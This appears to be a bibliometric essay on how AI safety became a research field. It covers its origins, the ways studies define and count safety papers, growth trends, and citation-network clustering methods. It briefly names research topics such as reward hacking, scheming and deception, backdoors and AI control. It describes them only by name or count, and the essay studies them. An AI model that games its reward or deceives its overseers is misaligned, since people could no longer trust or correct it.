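# How AI Safety Became a Distinct Research Field: Tracing It Through Publication Records

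## What counts as a research field, and where AI safety came from

AI safety is research to prevent harm from AI systems that behave in unintended or uncontrolled ways. Its best-known part is alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. AI safety researchers publish at machine learning conferences, in company reports, on the websites of non-profit institutes and on internet forums. Observers disagree about whether these researchers form a field of their own and whether that field broke away from mainstream machine learning. Mainstream machine learning here means the research published at the general conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

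Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in an online publication about AI, describes a community that has built a "parallel universe for knowledge creation", where young researchers train, find funding and publish their work outside universities and journals. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) instead presents AI safety as an extension of ordinary engineering safety. It cites as a reason its map of terms that occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed AI safety papers. The map has four clusters, including one on safe reinforcement learning (training a system by reward without letting it do damage) and one on supervised learning, mostly classification. Because it covers only peer-reviewed papers, the map leaves out forum posts and much of what non-profits write. The Transformer article is about those forums and non-profits, and leaves out most safety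 papers by people with no connection to them.

Part of the disagreement is about the name. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what makes research AI safety. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI safety as "an area of machine learning research", and by that definition it cannot be a field separate from machine learning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. That includes work on bias and privacy, which many people classify as AI ethics, the study of fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems in use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that the boundaries of a field influence what its researchers read, whom they work with, and whom governments and journalists treat as experts.

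### Four marks of a field

Sociologists of science have studied small research communities since the 1960s, usually under the name "specialties". Sjögårde and Ahlgren (2019), in *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications*, use a definition by Morris and van der Veer Martens: a specialty is a self-organised network of researchers who tend to study the same topics, go to the same conferences, cite one another and publish in the same journals. Other definitions add a core of researchers and a common vocabulary. Together they yield four marks that leave traces in publications:

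- Shared references: members cite one another, and the same earlier works, more than they cite outsiders.
- Shared collaborators: members write papers together, and a recognisable core of people keeps doing so.
- A shared vocabulary: titles and abstracts use terms that outsiders use rarely, or in another sense.
- Their own venues: members have conferences, workshops, journals or forums where they publish mainly for each other.

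Milojević and Leydesdorff (2012), in *Information Metrics (iMetrics)*, argue that a specialty needs a social identity as well as a distinct subject. The ties among its members must be much stronger than their ties to outsiders, even if the members work in departments that belong to another discipline. This matters for AI safety because its researchers are scattered, which makes their employers a poor guide to who belongs. An abstract by Ahmed and colleagues at CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, places members throughout the technology industry, academia and policy organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the same researchers' 2024 ethnography of the community found close-knit networks and shared jargon, along with a risk of intellectual monoculture.

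Milojević and Leydesdorff also show how to test for distinctness. They studied quantitative research on publications, which earlier authors had assigned to information science, to science studies or to neither. They collected 1,221 articles on the subject from three journals for the years 2007 to 2011, and 569 articles on other parts of information science. They first compared the three journals' articles with one another to measure variety within the specialty, then compared each journal's set with the outside articles. They found a core of researchers who used similar title words and shared a body of literature. A study of AI safety needs the same kind of baseline, because computer vision and reinforcement learning also differ in vocabulary and references, yet both are still considered part of machine learning.

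Researchers have also roughly estimated how large a specialty is. Sjögårde and Ahlgren report Thomas Kuhn's estimate of about 100 core researchers and a later estimate by Morris of about 1,000 researchers in total and 100 to 5,000 publications. Sjögårde and Ahlgren expect active specialties to be larger today because scientific output has grown. A few dozen people who cite each other are more likely to be working on a topic than to form a field.

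### What publication records contain

A citation is an entry in a paper's reference list that points to an earlier work. If each paper is a point and each citation an arrow, a body of literature forms a network. Petrovich's encyclopedia entry *Science mapping* describes two indirect links that analysts also use. Bibliographic coupling links two papers that share a reference, and co-citation links two papers that are both cited by a later one. Two alignment papers can therefore be closely linked even if neither mentions the other.

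A citation cluster is a group of papers that cite one another more than they cite the rest. Software finds the clusters, but the analyst sets the resolution, which controls how finely the software divides the literature. A coarse resolution may merge AI safety papers into machine learning, while a fine one may split them into several topics. Working with more than 30 million articles, Sjögårde and Ahlgren chose the resolution whose clusters best matched 1,119 journals, each of which they took to cover roughly one specialty. But Petrovich warns that there is no purely objective way to draw the limits of a field. The same article can belong to one area by its authors' affiliations and to another by its journal's topic.

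In a co-authorship network, the points are researchers and the links are shared papers. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, used such networks to look for when a field forms. They described how the number of links E grows with the number of authors N as E = aN^α, where a and α differ from field to field. The average author then has 2E/N = 2aN^(α−1) links, which rises as the field grows if α is greater than 1. At some point the separate teams join into a giant component, the largest connected part of the network, in which a chain of shared papers connects any two authors. All nine fields in the study went through this change, at sizes from 18 authors (H5N1 influenza) to 6,285 (sustainability science). In the pair's earlier work, cold fusion was the exception. Its α was about 1, so its authors never became more densely connected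 as their number grew. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) confirmed the general pattern across many more fields, using over 189,000 articles.

One of the nine fields, carbon nanotubes, is a subfield of another, nanotechnology, and both show the same transition. So a giant component among AI safety authors would be good evidence that they form a working community, but no evidence that the community is separate from machine learning.

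Citation clusters and co-authorship networks can also differ, because a person can belong to several specialties. Someone who publishes on both robotics and alignment connects the two groups of researchers, even if the two groups of papers don't cite each other.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. An analyst can use embeddings to measure how much the abstracts of AI safety papers differ from those of other machine learning papers. But researchers can write similar papers without engaging with each other's work. Transformer reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside AI models, tend to "rediscover" existing methods because they do not engage with the mainstream academic venues. Such papers would have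 embeddings similar to those of the older work but few citation links to it.

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review. Preprints are common throughout machine learning, but the use of forum posts sets AI safety apart. The large citation databases collect academic publications, so a study that relies on them can miss a good part of what AI safety researchers write for each other.

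### Where AI safety came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. According to its own history, MIRI began with the goal of accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem, more than a decade before people began calling it "alignment". Yudkowsky's blog posts from 2006 to 2012 led to the community blog LessWrong.

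The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the same problem at Oxford. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. It argues that designers would have to give such a system friendly goals from the start, since it might later resist any attempt to change them. Bostrom's example was a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The paper carries the address of Oxford's philosophy faculty, and none of its ten references is a machine learning paper. Two are by Yudkowsky, two are by Bostrom himself, and the others include books on nanotechnology and on the future of intelligent machines. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger readership. The early work had a poor reputation among scientists, and *Artificial Intelligence Safety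 and Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that people regarded the field as science fiction or pseudoscience.

In 2016 established computer scientists entered the field. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Its leader was Stuart Russell, whom *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) describes as co-author of the standard AI textbook. A notice from TerraSwarm (2016), a research programme that funded other work by one of the participants, lists seven co-investigators, all from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. The grant came from a philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, which wanted to help build the field. Its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) lists "establishing AI safety research as a field" among the benefits that justified the grant.

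"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Dario Amodei and colleagues, appeared the same year. Its authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they posed five problems in the language of machine learning:

- negative side effects, the damage a system does on the way to its goal;
- reward hacking, when a system scores well on the measure of success without doing the task;
- scalable oversight, how to supervise a system when checking everything it does would cost too much;
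- safe exploration, how to let a system try new actions without causing harm;
- robustness to distributional shift, how to keep a system reliable on inputs unlike its training data.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) presents these problems as a technical version of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns. (Its network measurements cover the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, not between AI safety and machine learning.) *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety back to technology ethics, science and technology studies and safety engineering, and dates its formalisation to the mid-2010s, when organisations began to adopt AI systems. Robustness and safe exploration would make sense as engineering problems to someone who had never read Bostrom, so we can't tell from the five problems alone which origins had more influence.

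The researchers closest to MIRI's way of working had their own online forum, the AI Alignment Forum, which opened in October 2018. It replaced a forum from around 2015, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*.

*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) counted publications and found a significant increase from 2015 onwards. Yet *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described a nascent community that had no independent conference, though its workshops and panels had become a regular part of NeurIPS, ICML and the general AI conference AAAI. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of machine learning researchers in which 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority and only 3% had never heard of it. But David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off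 alignment as "very fringe". These accounts can both be true, because the survey asked about "AI safety", which respondents could take to include ordinary reliability, while Krueger was speaking of alignment and of researchers who focus on existential risk.

The surge came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. MIRI dates a much wider discussion of extinction risk to 2023. Transformer's 2025 article reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with alignment mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had by then put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to advanced AI.

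MIRI, Bostrom's writings and the Alignment Forum began outside machine learning departments, while the Berkeley centre and "Concrete Problems" came from people already working in AI research.

### Three ways a field can form

A field can form when members of an older field leave it (secession), when outsiders bring a problem into an older field (import), or when a specialty grows inside one (specialisation). Each path should leave a different publication record.

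| Path | First authors' earlier work | Citations to machine learning | Venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secession | Papers at the machine learning conferences | Frequent at first, then falling | Machine learning conferences, then separate venues instead |
| Import | Little or none in machine learning | Rare at first, then rising | Outside venues, then machine learning conferences too |
| Specialisation | Papers at the machine learning conferences | Frequent throughout | Machine learning conferences and their workshops, with no separate venues |

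Secession has some support in sociological theory. The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed in 2005 that movements for intellectual change are more likely to emerge when high-status researchers have complaints about the main tendencies of their discipline. They added that such movements do better with access to funding and jobs, places to meet recruits, and a message that suits the concerns of people already in the discipline. Muehlhauser's interview with Frickel about the theory, published on MIRI's website as *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, suggests that people at the institute were interested in how new fields succeed. But MIRI's founders and Bostrom were not high-status insiders in machine learning. They had never belonged to the field, so they could not secede from it.

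A 2023 LessWrong post by Krueger also suggests that AI safety researchers outside academia were more like newcomers to machine learning than people who had left it. He listed the reasons these researchers gave him for not publishing at machine learning venues. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, which people who had left the field might also say. Another was that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, which former members of the field would know how to do. The list is one person's informal report, so it is limited evidence.

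If AI safety papers in a given year rarely cite mainstream machine learning, the two groups could be drifting apart, as in secession, or coming together, as in import. Telling these apart requires data from several years, and even then the trend can mislead. If thousands of newcomers arrive from other subjects, as the applications to MATS suggest may have happened, the average share of citations to machine learning can fall even if no machine learning researcher has left. An analyst therefore has to follow individual authors to detect secession.

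The prediction about venues is the weakest of the set. *Scientometrics*, a journal devoted to the quantitative study of science, has existed since 1978, but Milojević and Leydesdorff note that some authors still treat that specialty as part of information science. A separate AI safety conference or journal would therefore count against specialisation mainly if researchers used it instead of NeurIPS and ICML, not alongside them.

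Real fields also mix the paths. Convert and Heilbron (2007), in *Where did the new economic sociology come from?*, found that academic entrepreneurs of the 1980s gathered diverse researchers under a single label, and that these researchers were united less by a common approach than by the rivals they set themselves apart from. AI safety may similarly have taken its problem from philosophers and independent writers and its methods from machine learning, with one name covering both. If so, the three paths would describe different groups of authors within the field, and an average over all authors would not describe any of these groups.

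## Deciding which papers are AI safety papers

Testing any of these three paths requires a corpus, the set of papers that a study counts as AI safety papers. Every study of AI safety has had to draw its own boundary, because the field has no authoritative journal and the main research repositories have no category for it. In *How we define AI safety*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives both facts as reasons for writing a definition from scratch. ETO's definition covers about 45,000 articles from six years, while a search of a large citation database for "AI safety" or "safe AI" finds 608 from thirty years.

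Which papers are counted also affects how separate the field looks. Authors who put "AI safety" in an abstract probably identify with the field and cite others who do, so a corpus of their papers will tend to look self-contained. Adding every paper on robustness or explainability brings in thousands of researchers who have always worked in mainstream machine learning, which makes AI safety look like part of that field.

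### Keywords, canons, organisations and classifiers

The oldest method is a keyword search. Juric and colleagues wrote a separate query for each subfield and adjusted it on Scopus, a citation database, until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. They then ran the same queries on Web of Science and Google Scholar, and kept papers from 1985 to 2019. A 90% target limits how many irrelevant papers a search admits, but does not measure how many relevant ones it misses. The query for value alignment also required the word "ethics", so it would have missed a technical paper that never used the word. The query for interpretability accepted anything that combined "interpretable" or "interpretability" with "artificial intelligence". In the results on technical safety, *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most papers of any journal, with 249, and fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms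 were among the common techniques. Much of this corpus probably came from applied computing researchers who had no contact with the AI safety community.

For *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (2025), Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan searched Scopus for two phrases, "AI safety" and "safe AI", and found 608 records from 1995 to June 2025. Only 17 were from the NeurIPS proceedings. A 2026 count based on papers' content found more than 1,300 safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2019 and 2025. Gaps in Scopus may explain some of the difference, but most safety papers at these conferences probably use neither phrase.

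Vocabulary changes too, which is one reason ETO's *New features* calls keyword searches "brittle". Some researchers therefore use keywords only as a first pass. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords to search for papers, then used a language model to filter the results down to 6,442.

A hand-picked list of papers that experts consider central contains almost nothing irrelevant, but it omits whatever its compilers have not read or do not value, and it is usually too short for statistics. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post, describes a way to enlarge such a list. The author started with about 350 papers, collected about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's Claude models to select those that were clearly about AI safety. The database has since grown to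 nearly 4,000 papers. The author warns that it leans towards the starting papers, under-represents blog posts and probably lacks papers from 2020 and 2021. A growth curve drawn from it would therefore be too steep. The database is also a poor basis for testing whether AI safety is a separate field, because most of its papers were selected for citing other AI safety papers, so a finding that they cite one another would only reflect how they were chosen.

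Another method is to start from a list of organisations. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. Their main source, the open database OpenAlex, held no papers from Anthropic, so they added Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' own websites. This method can include reports that never went to a journal or conference, but it misses researchers outside the listed organisations, such as MIRI's staff and independent researchers. It can also miss papers from organisations on the list. When the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) mapped safety research at AI companies, a reader told the team that they had missed interpretability papers from Google DeepMind.

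ETO trained a classifier, a statistical model that sorts articles automatically. According to ETO's *Documentation*, its staff first labelled 2,806 articles by hand as relevant or not. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of these, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 simple rules, mostly keyword and date matches, to roughly label 15,000 more articles, and trained the model on those labels. In testing, 73.1% of the articles the model flagged were AI safety articles by ETO's definition (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the articles it should have found (its recall).

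If those rates held across the whole database, about 12,000 of ETO's 45,000 articles would not be about AI safety, and about 8,000 AI safety articles would be missing. These errors partly cancel out when counting papers, but not in a citation network, where the 12,000 ordinary AI papers would make AI safety look closer to the rest of AI than it is.

A large language model can classify papers without labelled examples by comparing each title and abstract with a definition the analyst writes into the prompt. Silva and Oduro (2026) chose this method for *Whose Safety?*, a study of how AI safety research treats racial harm, because the meaning of words depends on context. "Alignment", for example, can refer to matching up two images. Their first pass screened 69,290 papers from ten conferences and produced 3,172 safety candidates. A second pass checked how central safety was to each candidate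 and reduced the number to 2,182.

Silva and Oduro also ran a sample through a model from a different developer. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.89 on whether a paper concerned safety or ethics at all, but only 0.46 on whether the concern was central enough to count, although the two models gave the same answer to that second question 85% of the time. One of the researchers labelled the cases where the models disagreed and sided with the study's own model in 96 of 131. That check would not reveal papers that both models got wrong, and the method covers only what authors put in their abstracts.

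The main counts differ in size by a factor of more than 70.

| Study | Method | AI safety papers | Years | What gets a paper in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Keywords | More than 3,000 | 1985–2019 | A match with one of the subfield queries |
| Azmi and colleagues | Keywords | 608 | 1995–June 2025 | "AI safety" or "safe AI" in title, abstract or keywords |
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | Enlarged canon | Nearly 4,000 | From 2020 | Citing three papers on a starting list, then a language model's approval |
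| Strauss and colleagues | Organisations | 1,178 of 9,439 | January 2020–March 2025 | An author at one of 11 organisations, and a safety or reliability topic |
| ETO | Trained classifier | About 45,000 | 2018–2023 | A broad definition, applied to English-language AI research |
| Silva and Oduro | Language model | 2,182 of 69,290 | 2020–2025 | A narrow definition, applied to ten conferences |
| Three-conference count (2026) | Language model | 2,328 of 55,794 | 2019–2026 | A narrow definition, applied to ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS |

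### The broad count

ETO counts research as AI safety if it directly helps AI systems do their intended job in real use, with few harmful side effects. This usually includes work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment, monitoring and testing. It usually excludes philosophical argument about ethics, research agendas and most work on privacy, and policy papers are less likely to qualify. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is one of the field's best-known papers, but someone applying these rules strictly might exclude it because it mainly set out questions for future research. Including bias is also contentious. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that some people in the field criticised widening the term beyond existential risks, while others praised it.

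ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315%. Prominent clusters included algorithmic fairness and gender bias as well as data poisoning. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312% and an especially large jump in 2023. Both times, ETO estimated that AI safety made up about 2% of AI research.

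The newest release covers 2019 to 2024. ETO's Research Almanac, its online dashboard, lists 11,829 AI safety articles with an author in the United States, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. For all AI research, ETO lists 459,932 articles with an author in China, or 25%, which implies about 1.8 million worldwide. AI safety would then be about 3% of AI research.

Some of that rise from 2% may be rounding. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017 to 2022, and 30,000 is 2.5% of that. In 2025, ETO also removed Web of Science from its data, losing about 7% of its publications, and reworked its records of authors' employers, according to its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. ETO found no notable effect on its overall figures, but small differences between releases are still weak evidence of a trend.

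### The narrow count

The three-conference count covers every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it into one of four classes: AI safety; ethics and fairness; general capabilities; or truthfulness, reliability and explainability. The safety class covers problems of misalignment and of frontier models, the most capable ones. DeepSeek also rated how central safety was to each paper in this class, on a seven-point scale, and assigned the paper to one of 17 subdomains.

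The phrase search by Azmi and colleagues gives a rough check on the yearly trend.

| Year | Papers accepted at the three conferences | Safety papers | Share | Scopus records with "AI safety" or "safe AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 31 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 38 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 47 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 45 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 86 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 198 |
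| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 120 (to June) |
| 2026 | 11,979 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | – |

Safety papers made up 4.2% of all accepted papers over the eight years. The sharpest change came between 2023 and 2024, when their number rose 3.7-fold and their share nearly tripled. The number of Scopus records more than doubled in the same year. Silva and Oduro found a rise from 160 papers (1.5%) to 580 (4.0%) across their ten conferences, followed by 6.4% in 2025. Their result is not fully independent of this one, because they used similar classes and a model from the same DeepSeek family, and counted many of the same papers. The Scopus search shares neither the classes nor the model, so it is better evidence that the jump was real.

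Four subdomains account for 73% of the safety papers in the three-conference count. Interpretability has 657 papers, and alignment training has 457. Adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to cause errors, has 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 286. Safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164) come next. The much smaller subdomains are dangerous-capability evaluations (55), monitoring (53), multi-agent safety (45), scheming and deception (34), agent foundations (27), and policy and governance (26).

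The remaining five subdomains have fewer than ten papers each:

- control, or keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned (9);
- strategy and forecasting (8);
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave (5);
- biorisk (3);
- AI welfare (2).

Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain of AI safety from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, and work on scheming and deception grew from almost nothing.

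Interpretability is also the largest subdomain in Silva and Oduro's data, with 761 papers, or 35% of the total. But they found only 127 papers on adversarial robustness, compared with 422 on red-teaming. This may be partly because they classify robustness work as safety when the system is a language model or an agent, and as reliability when it is a narrow vision model. Interpretability's lead is therefore fairly secure, but the order of the subdomains below it depends on such rules.

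Papers on control and model organisms are rare at these three conferences but may be more common elsewhere. The count leaves out workshops, preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much AI safety research appears. It measures how much of that research has entered the main programmes of mainstream machine learning conferences, and is a poor measure of the size of the whole field.

### The field in 2023, counted both ways

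Under the narrow definition, the three conferences accepted 101 safety papers in 2023, up from 48 in 2022.

ETO's totals allow a rough estimate for 2023 under the broad definition. Growth of 312% means that the 2023 figure was 4.12 times the 2018 figure, which is about 33% a year if growth was steady. At that rate, a total of 45,000 articles implies about 3,300 in 2018 and 13,600 in 2023. The real 2023 number was probably higher, because ETO reported an especially large jump that year. The estimate can be checked against the earlier release, which covers 2017–2022. It shares five years with the 2018–2023 release, so the difference of 15,000 between their totals should be roughly the 2023 figure minus the 2017 figure. Steady growth in the earlier series would put 2017 at about 2,200 articles, and therefore 2023 at about 17,000. The broad definition thus gives somewhere between 14,000 and 17,000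 articles for 2023, well over a hundred times the narrow count.

Most of the gap in size comes from where the analysts looked. ETO searched all English-language AI research, hundreds of thousands of articles a year, while the three conferences accepted 6,619 papers in 2023. The shares are much closer, at about 2% of the articles over ETO's whole period and 1.5% of the conference papers in 2023.

The choice of definition still greatly affects the count of safety papers. Silva and Oduro classified 1,778 fairness and discrimination papers from their ten conferences as ethics rather than safety. ETO's definition of AI safety would include many of them. Counting all of them as safety papers would raise the total from 2,182 to 3,960.

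The definitions also affect how fast the field appears to grow. ETO's count rose about fourfold in the five years to 2023, starting from thousands of articles on established topics such as explainability. The narrow count rose elevenfold in four years, but it started from nine papers. If the conferences had accepted five more safety papers in 2019, the increase would have been sevenfold.

The narrow count greatly understates how much AI research aims to make systems dependable. But most authors in the broad count never belonged to the community that grew up around MIRI and Bostrom, so their citations are little help in judging whether that community is distinct.

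### How growth curves mislead

All of AI is growing, so the number of safety papers would rise even if safety's share stayed the same. If N is the number of all papers in a year and s is the share about safety, the number of safety papers is S = N × s. Between two years,

S₂/S₁ = (N₂/N₁) × (s₂/s₁).

The number of safety papers at the three conferences grew 111-fold between 2019 and 2026. The total number of accepted papers grew 4.4-fold and the share about safety grew 25-fold, so the conferences' expansion explains only a small part of the rise.

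The growth of AI research as a whole explains much more of the increase in safety articles in ETO's American figures. Between 2019 and 2024, AI safety articles with an author in the United States grew by 66% and all AI articles by 35%, so safety's share of American AI research rose by about 23% (1.66 / 1.35 = 1.23). In China, safety articles grew by 365% and all AI articles by 119%, so safety's share roughly doubled.

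Researchers might also relabel their work as a term becomes fashionable. A method described as improving "robustness" in 2018 might be presented as "AI safety" in 2024, and a keyword search would then count a new safety paper. Relabelling probably doesn't explain the whole jump between 2023 and 2024, because it would have made the Scopus phrase count grow faster than the counts based on content, and the phrase count grew more slowly. Silva and Oduro also found that safety became more central to the papers in their safety class as the class grew. Neither point is conclusive, since a language model that reads an abstract may itself give weight to the label.

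Definitions that refer to particular kinds of AI system cause a similar problem. Silva and Oduro counted attacks on language models as safety research, but not attacks on narrow vision models. As researchers turned from vision models to language models, more of their papers would have counted as safety papers even if their interests had not changed. The jump in 2024 came soon after ChatGPT's release, so this effect could explain part of it. An analyst could test this by recounting the papers with one rule for attacks on every kind of model.

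Data for the latest years are often incomplete. ETO warns that its data for the most recent two years may have substantial gaps because databases take time to add new publications. Its growth figure for 2018 to 2023, published when 2023 was the latest year, may therefore be too low. The Scopus series appears to fall in 2025 only because Azmi and colleagues collected their data that June. In the three-conference count, the 2026 total excludes NeurIPS papers, but the share is still usable because the three conferences have had similar shares.

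Even an accurate curve would not show that AI safety has separated from machine learning, because a topic can grow quickly and remain part of its parent field. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that articles on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024, and language-model research is still a central part of machine learning. A rising share of safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR is expected under specialisation, and also under import if outsiders have begun to publish there. The rise counts against the plainest form of secession, in which safety researchers as a group abandon the general conferences, but it cannot rule out smaller departures. If a researcher stops submitting to NeurIPS and writes only for the AI Alignment Forum, their later work is missing from a corpus of conference papers, and safety's share of the remaining papers can still rise.

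## Reading citation networks for signs of separation

Reference lists are better evidence of whose work safety researchers build on than the number of safety papers at a conference. If AI safety were separating from machine learning, its papers would cite one another more and the rest of machine learning less, and other machine learning researchers would gradually stop citing them.

### Three ways to link papers

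Analysts link papers by direct citation, co-citation or bibliographic coupling. Five invented papers show how the results differ.

| Paper | Year | Subject | Papers it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2015 | Reinforcement learning | None of these |
| B | 2016 | AI safety | None of these |
| C | 2020 | AI safety | A and B |
| D | 2021 | Robotics | A and B |
| E | 2024 | AI safety | B and C |

Direct citation gives six links here: C–A, C–B, D–A, D–B, E–B and E–C.

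A and B have a co-citation link of strength 2 because C and D each cite both. B and C have a link of strength 1 because E cites both. D and E have no co-citation links because no paper has cited them yet.

C and D are the closest pair by bibliographic coupling because they share two references. E shares one reference with each of them. A and B are not coupled to any other paper because they cite nothing in the set.

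Bibliographic coupling links papers that cite the same sources, so it can group a safety paper with a robotics paper even if neither cites the other. Two communities can keep citing the same machine learning classics long after they stop reading each other's new papers, so a study of separation needs direct citations as well as coupling.

Co-citation is a poor choice for mapping AI safety research because it leaves out recent papers that nobody has cited yet, as *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) points out. About nine in ten of the safety papers in the three-conference count date from 2024 or later.

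Specialists disagree about whether direct citation or coupling is more accurate. Klavans (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, took articles with at least 100 references and checked how far each method gathered those references into the same clusters. Direct citation did best. Waltman, Boyack and colleagues (2019), in *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications*, judged accuracy by similarity of wording in papers from cell biology, condensed matter physics and economics, and found coupling more accurate. The size of the dataset may explain part of the disagreement. Sjögårde and Ahlgren note that direct citation performs well on large datasets that cover long periods, while coupling may suit small and medium ones. A few thousand recent safety papers would make a small dataset. For a map of all science,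 coupling also requires more computation, since Sjögårde and Ahlgren's database held about 600 million direct citations but roughly 100 billion coupling links.

### From links to a map

To find clusters, software commonly looks for the grouping with the highest modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share that would fall there by chance:

Q = Σ [ L/m − γ (K/2m)² ]

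The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of links inside a group, K is the total number of link ends attached to its papers, m is the number of links in the whole network, and γ is the resolution.

The five papers have six direct links, so m = 6. Putting all five in one group gives Q = 1 − γ. Putting the safety papers (B, C and E) in one group and the other two (A and D) in another keeps four of the six links inside groups and gives Q = 0.67 − 0.56γ. At γ = 1, the split scores 0.11 and the single group scores 0, so the software separates safety from the rest. At γ = 0.5, with the same papers and references, the single group scores higher (0.50 against 0.39), so the software keeps all five together.

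*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did this for science as a whole. CSET started with about 55 million articles that had at least one reference and one citation, joined by 1.4 billion direct links. It tried 20 resolution settings and chose the one whose average cluster size was closest to the target of several hundred articles. Deleting clusters with fewer than 50 articles left 126,915 clusters, and CSET then added tens of millions of less well-connected articles to them.

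With a target of that size, the map shows topics rather than whole fields, so a field with thousands of papers will usually appear as several clusters, whether or not its members form a community. Citations also often cross cluster boundaries. Rahkovsky and colleagues checked 1.6 million review articles, which usually cover one coherent topic, and found that on average only 24% of a review's references were in its own cluster. It is therefore normal for papers in a safety cluster to cite many papers outside it.

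### The CSET study of 2022

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used CSET's map to find where safety research sat within machine learning. They covered only technical research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be instead of receiving a fixed one.

They worked in four steps:

1. They drew up keywords from three overviews of the field. The list included "adversarial example", "safe exploration", "inverse reinforcement learning" and "corrigibility". They left out "distributional shift" because researchers use it across much of machine learning.
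2. They looked for clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least 50% were AI papers. There were 42.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers in each cluster and discarded those that were mainly about something else, such as spelling correction or electronic health records. That left 13.
4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

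| Area | Main contents of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Interpreting models, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
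| Reward learning | Robots learning from and working with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning and human feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

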